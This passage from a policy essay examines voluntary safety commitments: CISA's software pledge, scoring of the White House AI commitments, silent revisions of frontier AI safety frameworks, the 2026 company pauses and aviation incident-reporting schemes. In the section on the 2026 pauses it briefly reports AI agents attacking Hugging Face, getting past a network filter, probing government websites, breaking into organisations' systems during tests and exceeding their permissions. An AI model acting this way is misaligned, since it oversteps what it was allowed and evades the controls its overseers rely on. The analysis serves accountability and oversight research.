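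Cable told The Record that CISA planned to work with a civil-society organisation because the agency did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter" of the pledge. CISA would not remove companies that failed to report, so that customers could see which had signed and done nothing. A web page with links to progress reports was meant to make it obvious which companies had not reported. In practice, customers had to compare the ten names on that page with more than 250 signatories on another, then search for reports that CISA had missed.

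Neither CISA nor a civil-society group appears to have published the planned review. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and in April 2025 the other two senior advisers behind the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced that they were leaving too. An unnamed person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge but give it so few resources that it would effectively close. In November 2026, Lord and Zabierek founded a non-profit organisation, partly to measure the state of software security. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) announces no review of the pledge, though the organisation could presumably conduct one.

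CISA's pledge programme depends on a few officials, a weakness it shares with many voluntary schemes. The carmakers' figures came out every year through a change of government, and a private institute with its own funding helped publish them. The pledge had no such second publisher.

### What software companies changed

Some signatories improved their products. Cable said that Fortinet had begun requiring customers to receive automatic security updates and that Microsoft had extended multi-factor authentication. Other companies told The Record that they were helping customers move away from old products that no longer received automatic updates, or giving them more detailed activity logs. According to Bright Defense, Sophos acknowledged in July 2025 that it had made progress but had not fully reached every goal. Such an admission is useful to customers, and a company that treated the pledge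 purely as marketing would have little reason to make it.

It is unclear how many of these changes the pledge caused. CISA invited companies to sign even if they already met a goal, and to describe how they met it, so a report can be accurate and contain nothing new. Large companies also had their own security programmes, and Bugcrowd observed that Google and Microsoft had aligned theirs with the pledge. Cable claimed that the pledge let companies make small improvements faster than before. That is plausible, but testing it would require figures from before May 2024 and from similar companies that did not sign.

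The pledge may have had more effect through private meetings than through public reports. CISA held monthly sessions where signatories presented their technical work to about 150 people, under a rule that nobody could be quoted by name. Cable said companies spoke more frankly there. Such meetings can improve practice, but they do not make companies accountable to the public, because customers cannot learn from them which companies are behind.

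CISA warns that a company successfully removing a type of flaw may report more flaws for a while, because it is looking for them. A customer who chose the supplier with the fewest entries in the public database could therefore end up with the one that searched least.

### Turning the White House commitments into 30 questions

The White House commitments on AI had no numerical targets and no deadlines for particular steps. The models they covered also changed. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company behind the leaders could release a model much better than its previous ones and still argue that it was outside the commitments' scope.

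Wang and colleagues therefore had to construct a test. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to words in the original text. For instance, they made four questions from one sentence containing general promises to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. To get the point for its safety team, a company had to identify the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

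The researchers applied these questions to 16 companies, making 480 judgements in all. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, policies and blog posts, and left out leaks and press reports so that each company would control its own score. Two researchers judged every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. If two people with the same documents and questions disagree on a quarter of cases, a company accused of breaking a promise will usually have a respectable argument that it kept it.

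A score of 1 means that the researchers found enough public evidence that a company had taken the action being scored, and a score of 0 means that they did not. A 0 does not prove a breach, because the company may have kept its promise without saying so publicly, or the researchers may have missed the evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it signed in July 2024, only five months before the cutoff for evidence. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish, so the researchers suspect a selection effect, in which the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Without scores from before the signing, the study cannot show whether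 the commitments caused anything.

### What the scores reward

Each of the 30 questions counts equally, but seven concern public reporting and only three concern the protection of model weights. A company could therefore raise its score much more by improving its documents than by improving its security.

The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, with watermarks or other methods, had the highest score, at 92%. Many companies received all four points because they made no audio or image models. A company with 11 points out of 30, four of them awarded for this reason, would score 37%. Without the questions that did not apply, it would have 7 out of 26, or 27%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on this commitment, so the automatic points explain only part of the high score. Most of the eight belonged to the same industry body for labelling content, which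 gave them a shared technical standard to follow.

Companies also did well where disclosure helps sales. All 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing had covered every area of risk in the commitment, and they were also the only two with an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection had enough evidence of a safety team with real resources or authority. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

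The result that attracted most concern was on the security of model weights. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while its detailed scores give an average of 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the summary but full marks in the detailed scores. With only 16 companies and three questions, a different reading of one company's documents moves the average by six percentage points. Both averages are low, and both sets of scores support the finding that most companies had published nothing sufficient.

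It is less clear what this shows about security itself, because a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights, since the description could help a thief. But for each of the three questions, at least one company had sufficient public evidence, so some disclosure must be possible without great danger. Eight companies scored zero on outside reporting of flaws, where the average was 34%, and those zeros are harder to excuse. This commitment was about offering rewards to people who find weaknesses in AI systems, and a reward nobody knows about cannot attract them. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of inaction on this commitment than on weight security.

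The scoring could also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct worked against the promise. With a promise as broad as "protecting children", they had no agreed way to weigh the helpful conduct against the harmful.

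### When companies judge themselves

Several signatories published their own accounts of how they had met the White House commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting and required more than that for information sharing. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

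Neither company necessarily meant to mislead anyone. The commitment on information sharing did not specify what kind of information would be enough, so Meta could interpret it as it did. But when a company both interprets its promise and decides whether it has kept it, outsiders learn little from a favourable verdict. Anthropic's format was more useful. Its web page lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, so readers can see which action is supposed to satisfy which promise and dispute the match, although the page does not establish that the actions were sufficient.

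On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of more testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Her findings broadly agree with the later scores, which makes it less likely that those scores merely reflect how the researchers searched. But the two inquiries are not fully independent, because both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

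The researchers recommend that future commitments specify their goal and the evidence that would show it has been reached. They also suggest a public report after six months and want promises to fit each company's role. Fitting promises to roles can be practical. In 2024, the White House obtained a separate set of commitments against sexual images made or shared without consent, and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to their platforms.

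### Dates without a public measure

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is more specific about organisation than the 2023 commitments, but less specific about conduct. It sets out four layers of checks, from internal controls up to a board committee. But much of the text describes what the companies believe they should do, which is weaker than saying what they will do, and it includes no penalties.

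The meeting of 3 December 2026 made the promises easier to check, because it attached dates to them. CNA (2026) reported these from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
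- By 31 January 2027, the companies committed to have minimum internal standards for these controls. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has announced an auditor, and the deadlines are close enough that the same officials will probably still be in office. This improves on the 2023 commitments, which set no deadlines. The board review is the weakest promise because companies only aim to hold a meeting by the target date, so holding it later would not break the promise.

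The order of the dates is also odd. The auditor is due to be appointed a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committee may meet to review compliance on the day those standards come into existence. Appointing the auditor early could help if the auditor comments on the standards while the company is still writing them. But the committee will have very little conduct to review at its first meeting, so a favourable conclusion in January should be treated as weak evidence of compliance.

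The larger gap is that the standards are internal and the reported milestones set no minimum for them. Company A could require a person to approve every action a model takes outside a closed test system, Company B could require a weekly look at the logs, and both would have met the deadline. The milestones also include announcing a process but not publishing the auditor's findings or the committee's review. Customers and legislators could therefore know that six companies have auditors without learning what the auditors found. Who may serve as an auditor and how independent they must be are separate problems.

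The carmakers' pledge suggests a modest remedy. Its test was not demanding, but it was the same for all 20 companies, and the results appeared side by side every year. The signatories of the Accord could likewise all report the same figures, such as how many times a model got past its access controls in a quarter and how long the company took to notice. Companies that monitor more closely would find more cases, so readers would need to treat these figures as cautiously as CISA's counts of software flaws. The figures would be less simple than the share of cars with working brakes, but they would still give outsiders something to ask about.

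### Whether repeated scoring increases disclosure

Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments once, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which they modelled their method, has a longer record. Academic researchers led from Stanford University started it in 2023 to score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The index helps to show whether companies disclose more when they know someone will publish their scores, though it does not test compliance with any promise.

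Developers' average disclosure score rose at first, from 37 out of 100 for ten developers in October 2023 to 58 for 14 developers in May 2024. The eight developers scored both times also improved, so the new entrants do not explain the rise. However, the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, whereas in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and developers used these to disclose things they had not published before. This direct request may have contributed as much to the increase as embarrassment about the earlier scores did. The public still received new information within seven months without any law requiring it.

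The improvement did not last, and the average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. That fall exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the researchers had revised many of the questions and added companies, including xAI. Still, repeated scoring had clearly not made the industry steadily more open. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result makes it hard to argue that commercial secrecy rules out detailed disclosure, although its business customers may value documentation more than consumer chatbot users do.

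A low score has consequences for a company only if somebody acts on it. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's research on an older index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and found that the scores were useful to campaigners because they were easy to understand and newsworthy. Customers could use AI scores in the same way, for example by asking a supplier for the missing information before signing a contract. Bright Defense similarly recommends that software buyers ask signatories of CISA's pledge what they changed after signing, and ask other suppliers for equivalent evidence.

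## Companies' power to rewrite their own safety frameworks

A precisely worded commitment helps outsiders only while it is in force. A company can rewrite its own safety framework and then, without breaking a promise, do what the earlier version ruled out. Even an unchanged framework can leave so much to the company's judgement that almost nothing would count as a breach.

### How a safety framework works

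Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then rules: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the company must have certain protections in place. A complete rule has four parts:

- A capability threshold, which is the level of ability the company treats as dangerous. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.
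- A test of whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers have to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a half-hearted test would miss some of them.
- A required safeguard. Some safeguards prevent misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Others stop thieves from copying the model's weights.
- A consequence if the safeguard is missing. The company holds back the model's release or, at higher levels of danger, stops developing it.

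OpenAI's framework has a second threshold, "Critical", for abilities that create a new kind of severe threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, whereas a Critical model needs them during development. If a finished model reaches the High threshold in March but its filters are not ready until June, the release has to wait three months, and that delay may cost the company far more than the filters do.

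Not every framework has all four parts. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

### Which signatories published a framework

Each of those twelve frameworks comes from one of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects their public versions and dates. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Naver and Magic published theirs in June and July 2024. The other seven companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris summit, which the Seoul commitments had set as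 the deadline. xAI published a draft and replaced it with a final version in August.

Companies published seven frameworks in two weeks, which is good evidence that the promise to publish by a set date had some additional effect, at least on timing. The promise cannot explain the three oldest frameworks, which already existed when it was made.

Six signatories had still published nothing by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two did less than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

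### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard.

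Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so low scores partly reflect a young field. But the researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A lack of known methods cannot explain that gap, because each of these practices already appears in some company's framework.

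The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and board risk committees, which AI companies could copy. Analysing risk is harder, and even the combined best practices would score only 39%. For example, no company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them succeed.

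These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. A company whose models are far from any threshold can promise a lot while giving up little, which may be why companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 came third, with 24%. SaferAI, which produced the study, disclosed that it had contributed to G42's framework. The study scored Anthropic's framework as it stood before its 2026 rewrite.

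### How "may" hides a breach

Stelling and colleagues scored "we may" lower than "we will", and this difference in wording affects whether outsiders can detect a breach. Suppose a company promises that it *will* pause training if a model crosses a threshold and its security is inadequate. An outsider who learns that both conditions were met and training continued has found a breach. If the company had said only that it *may* pause, continuing to train would not have broken its commitment.

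This wording affects p, the chance in the earlier formula that somebody detects a breach. Suppose an outsider has a 60% chance of learning that the model crossed the threshold and, independently, a 50% chance of learning that security was inadequate. If everyone can see that training continued, p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 under "will". Under "may", there is no breach to detect, however much the company discloses.

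Many frameworks let the company judge whether to act on a serious risk. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it would decide both whether a risk was unjustifiable and whether to act on it. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain. No company scored above 50% on having a clear policy to halt development, and many scored 25% or less.

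Flexible wording can reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody knows for certain which safeguards will work on models that do not exist yet, and a company could waste effort on a measure it chose too early. But this argument supports flexibility about which safeguard to use much more strongly than flexibility about whether to have an adequate safeguard at all.

Companies can also loosen firm wording when they revise their frameworks. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, using new tests and revised ideas about how harm might occur. In the September version, it wrote that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary.

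### Rewriting as a third option

The condition for keeping a promise in the first section, c ≤ p × q × L, assumes that a company must either keep its promise or break it. If the company can also rewrite the promise, it may lose less by doing so. Let r be the loss from rewriting, mostly lost trust, and assume that the new version costs nothing to follow. The company then benefits from keeping the original promise only if c is no greater than r and no greater than p × q × L, the expected loss from a breach.

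Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $20 million and breaking it would cost an expected $30 million. If those were its only choices, the company would keep the promise. But if rewriting the promise would cost only $5 million in bad publicity, the company would save $15 million by rewriting it. Stronger penalties for breaches would not change this. To make the promise hold, outsiders would have to raise the cost of rewriting it, which they can do only if they notice the change.

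xAI's first framework shows how easily they could miss one. The draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework in August left them out, according to findings by the monitoring project AI Lab Watch that Stelling and colleagues cite. xAI did not formally break a promise, because the thresholds were in a draft, and it may have had other reasons for dropping them. But someone who read only the final version would not know that Grok 4 had crossed anything.

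Version numbers do not reliably show whether a framework has changed, either. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file without changing its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta removed words from its statement of scope, so that the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones.

### Measuring silent revision

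The silent revision rate is the share of material changes to a safety framework that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision. A change is material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, devised the measure and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies.

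For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn about it. That account could be a changelog, an announcement or a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit. A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Otherwise, it is silent. There are two versions of the rate:

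strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog describes four clearly, covers three with the phrase "updated testing procedures", which doesn't show whether they became stricter or looser, and omits the other three. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

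The real figures were close to those in this example. Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, 64% of 392 material changes were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The last column of the table excludes newly added commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them |
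|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

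The overall rates exclude xAI, which made 88 material changes over four revisions and published no account of them. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Longer explanations did not clearly help readers. Silence about changes was more closely related to how many separate items a company listed than to how many words it wrote, although eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly. Redlines worked better than written summaries. Anthropic's redline for its early April 2026 revision marked all five material changes, but with the two accompanying summaries alone, two would have counted as silent under the strict standard. Readers still cannot tell from a redline which edits matter, so Zhu proposes that laws requiring companies to explain their revisions should also require a list of every material change and its direction.

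### Which changes stay silent

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the weakening share of all changes is 48%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the additions are as demanding as the commitments that companies loosened, and a count does not measure that. Zhu also classed changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without these mixed changes, the 75% falls to 70%.

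Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to describe weakenings only vaguely. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though several of these contained only two to four strengthenings.

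This pattern could come from someone trying to hide bad news, or from a changelog writer who was proud of the new measures and described them in more detail. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the effect on an outsider trying to detect a retreat is the same either way.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu, its only author, was also its only human coder. Zhu wrote the rules and made the final decisions, while Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and its revisions are among those studied.

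When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided, and the strict rate falls to 49% if each section of a framework counts as one unit. These results support the conclusion that companies' accounts miss or blur around half or more of what changes, but they are not precise enough to rank companies that are a few percentage points apart.

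### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

In September 2023, Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that this first version mentioned rivals only in a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

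Anthropic had already loosened this promise once, in October 2024, when it replaced the general pause with a promise to "act promptly" to reduce the risk if the next level of safeguards was not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Anthropic also widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Some firm rules remained. In the May 2025 version, for instance, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model reached a certain level before its security did.

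Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the remaining promises that the company would pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

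- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements planned for more capable models. A RAND report had found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

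Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the two-developer game from earlier, plus the claim that a careful company does more good by staying in the race. The claim may be true, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could use it to justify never pausing. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

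In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did. It turned its more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. It will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

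Williams and Freund initially objected that dropping its commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a published report of high risk would cause much less alarm than a broken promise. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

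They later viewed the rewrite more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for rivals had made the old promise conditional. Anthropic could have left the promise in place and relied on the exception, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not honour.

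Although Anthropic was honest about its constraints, it no longer promises to pause when pausing is expensive and rivals are close behind, which is when such a promise is most useful to outsiders. Because it made the change before those circumstances arose, nobody will find out whether it would have kept the original promise.

Anthropic's explanation of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words and discussed the end of the pause at length, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes even in general terms. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a redline for every other revision since May 2025, but not for this one, which was the largest.

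Anthropic's old policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic says that having to meet its own standard pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated the new level of safeguards in May 2025. Although this is the company's own account, it is plausible because the policy tied a specific safeguard to a specific threshold.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

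When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it instead kept its rules and added an exception, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI disclosed this change as item 11 of a 12-item changelog.

The exception makes a breach harder to identify. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard and cited a rival's release, an outsider would need to know whether the rival's model had reached the threshold and how good its safeguards were. Companies publish little about either, and OpenAI itself might have to guess about its rival's model.

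Other frameworks also depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on a release. Meta's 2025 thresholds applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If three developers have safeguards of strength 5, 4 and 3, and each may drop to the level of its weakest rival, the first two can fall to 3 without breaking a promise. If the third then falls to 2, the others can do the same. However, the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. By contrast, Anthropic's new policy promises to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

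OpenAI's changelog did not mention two other changes in the same revision, so readers were much less likely to notice them than the more dramatic exception for rivals. Under a footnote, smaller or modified versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. OpenAI had also promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but the revision left this to the company's discretion.

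### The pauses of 2026

Companies also held back in 2026, even though this slowed them down. Their frameworks may have led to these decisions, but an alarming incident or outside pressure could also explain them.

The closest match between a company's actions and its written rules came on 7 August. OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The pause was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards during development at that level. But less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI might have tightened its controls even without a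 framework.

An incident is the more likely explanation for the next two pauses. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In late September, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models more broadly. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked this pause to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both reports point to an incident rather than a threshold in the framework.

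The public record does not show whether OpenAI's safety framework led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra just before the White House Accord. The model, planned for release in October, did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Cancelling the release after a failed test is consistent with applying a safety framework, but a model can exceed its permissions without crossing any of the thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was also recovering from several incidents and about to sign the Accord, either of which could have influenced the decision. OpenAI could have made the reason clearer by naming the rule, if any, that required it to cancel the release.

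Anthropic's restraint is the clearest case of a company pausing without having promised to. In its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The pause came six months after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge, so a short, partial pause evidently did not require the pledge. But Anthropic had dropped the pledge because it feared stopping while its rivals carried on, and its main rival was also pausing that August.

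## Reporting accidents and breaches without punishment

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed incidents that outsiders might never have heard about if the companies had kept quiet. A company that reports its own mistake gives regulators, customers and rivals something to use against it. Punishing everyone who reports teaches others to stay silent, but if reporting always brought immunity, wrongdoers could escape punishment simply by confessing. Protected reporting is a compromise that, under certain conditions, spares people some or all of the punishment for errors they report themselves.

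### When it pays to report

The formula for keeping a promise can be adapted to this choice. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude and says nothing faces an expected loss of p × q × L, because the regulator may find out and may then impose a penalty. Let s be the penalty the pilot faces after reporting. If penalties are all that matter to the pilot, reporting pays when

s ≤ p × q × L.

Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of learning about the error without a report and a 50% chance of then suspending the pilot's licence, which would cost the pilot $20,000 in lost pay. The expected cost of staying silent is 0.1 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $1,000. If reporting led to certain suspension, it would cost $20,000 and hardly anyone would report. If the regulator waives the penalty, a pilot who reports loses only the time it takes to fill in a form.

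But a pilot who skipped a safety check on purpose could use the same waiver to avoid even the $1,000. Schemes therefore exclude deliberate acts. They also set deadlines so that nobody can delay reporting until they see whether the regulator finds out. Some schemes hide the reporter's identity or send the reports to a neutral body. The regulator still has to look for violations itself, because someone who is certain they won't be caught has no reason to seek a waiver.

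### How NASA handles a pilot's report

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. United shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that people would be reluctant to confess to the regulator that could punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

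Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard can file a report. NASA then handles it in steps:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
2. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
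4. Staff delete anything else that might identify the people involved, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

Crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA passes these reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

Reporters get two kinds of protection, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The first is that the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone, again except for crimes and accidents. The second applies if the FAA learns about a violation from another source. It can then still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

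- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The five-year condition stops people from using reports to excuse repeated violations. According to AOPA, pilots often file to get the waiver, so self-interest accounts for at least some reports.

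NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, it now receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Some led to simple repairs. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might not see in bad weather.

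These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it prevents. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and there is no second US airspace without ASRS for comparison. The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft.

### Reports that stay with the airline

Airlines run a second kind of scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under agreements with the FAA and usually a union. An employee reports to the airline within 24 hours, and a committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report and what action, if any, should follow. Unlike in ASRS, the FAA helps judge each case.

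If an employee's report is the only source of information about the event, the FAA takes no action and the airline may not use the report to discipline the employee. If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning or a letter of correction, and the airline can require more training. The committee should reject reports that involve crime or "intentional disregard for safety". Under FAA guidance, a rejected report also loses its protection from public disclosure.

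One such decision led to an audit by the US Department of Transportation's (DOT) internal watchdog. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso died while checking an aircraft for an oil leak as two pilots ran its engine. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The committee's FAA member, who had previously flown for the same airline, later shared a confidential complaint about the decision with the airline and the union. The pilots received warning letters, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline.

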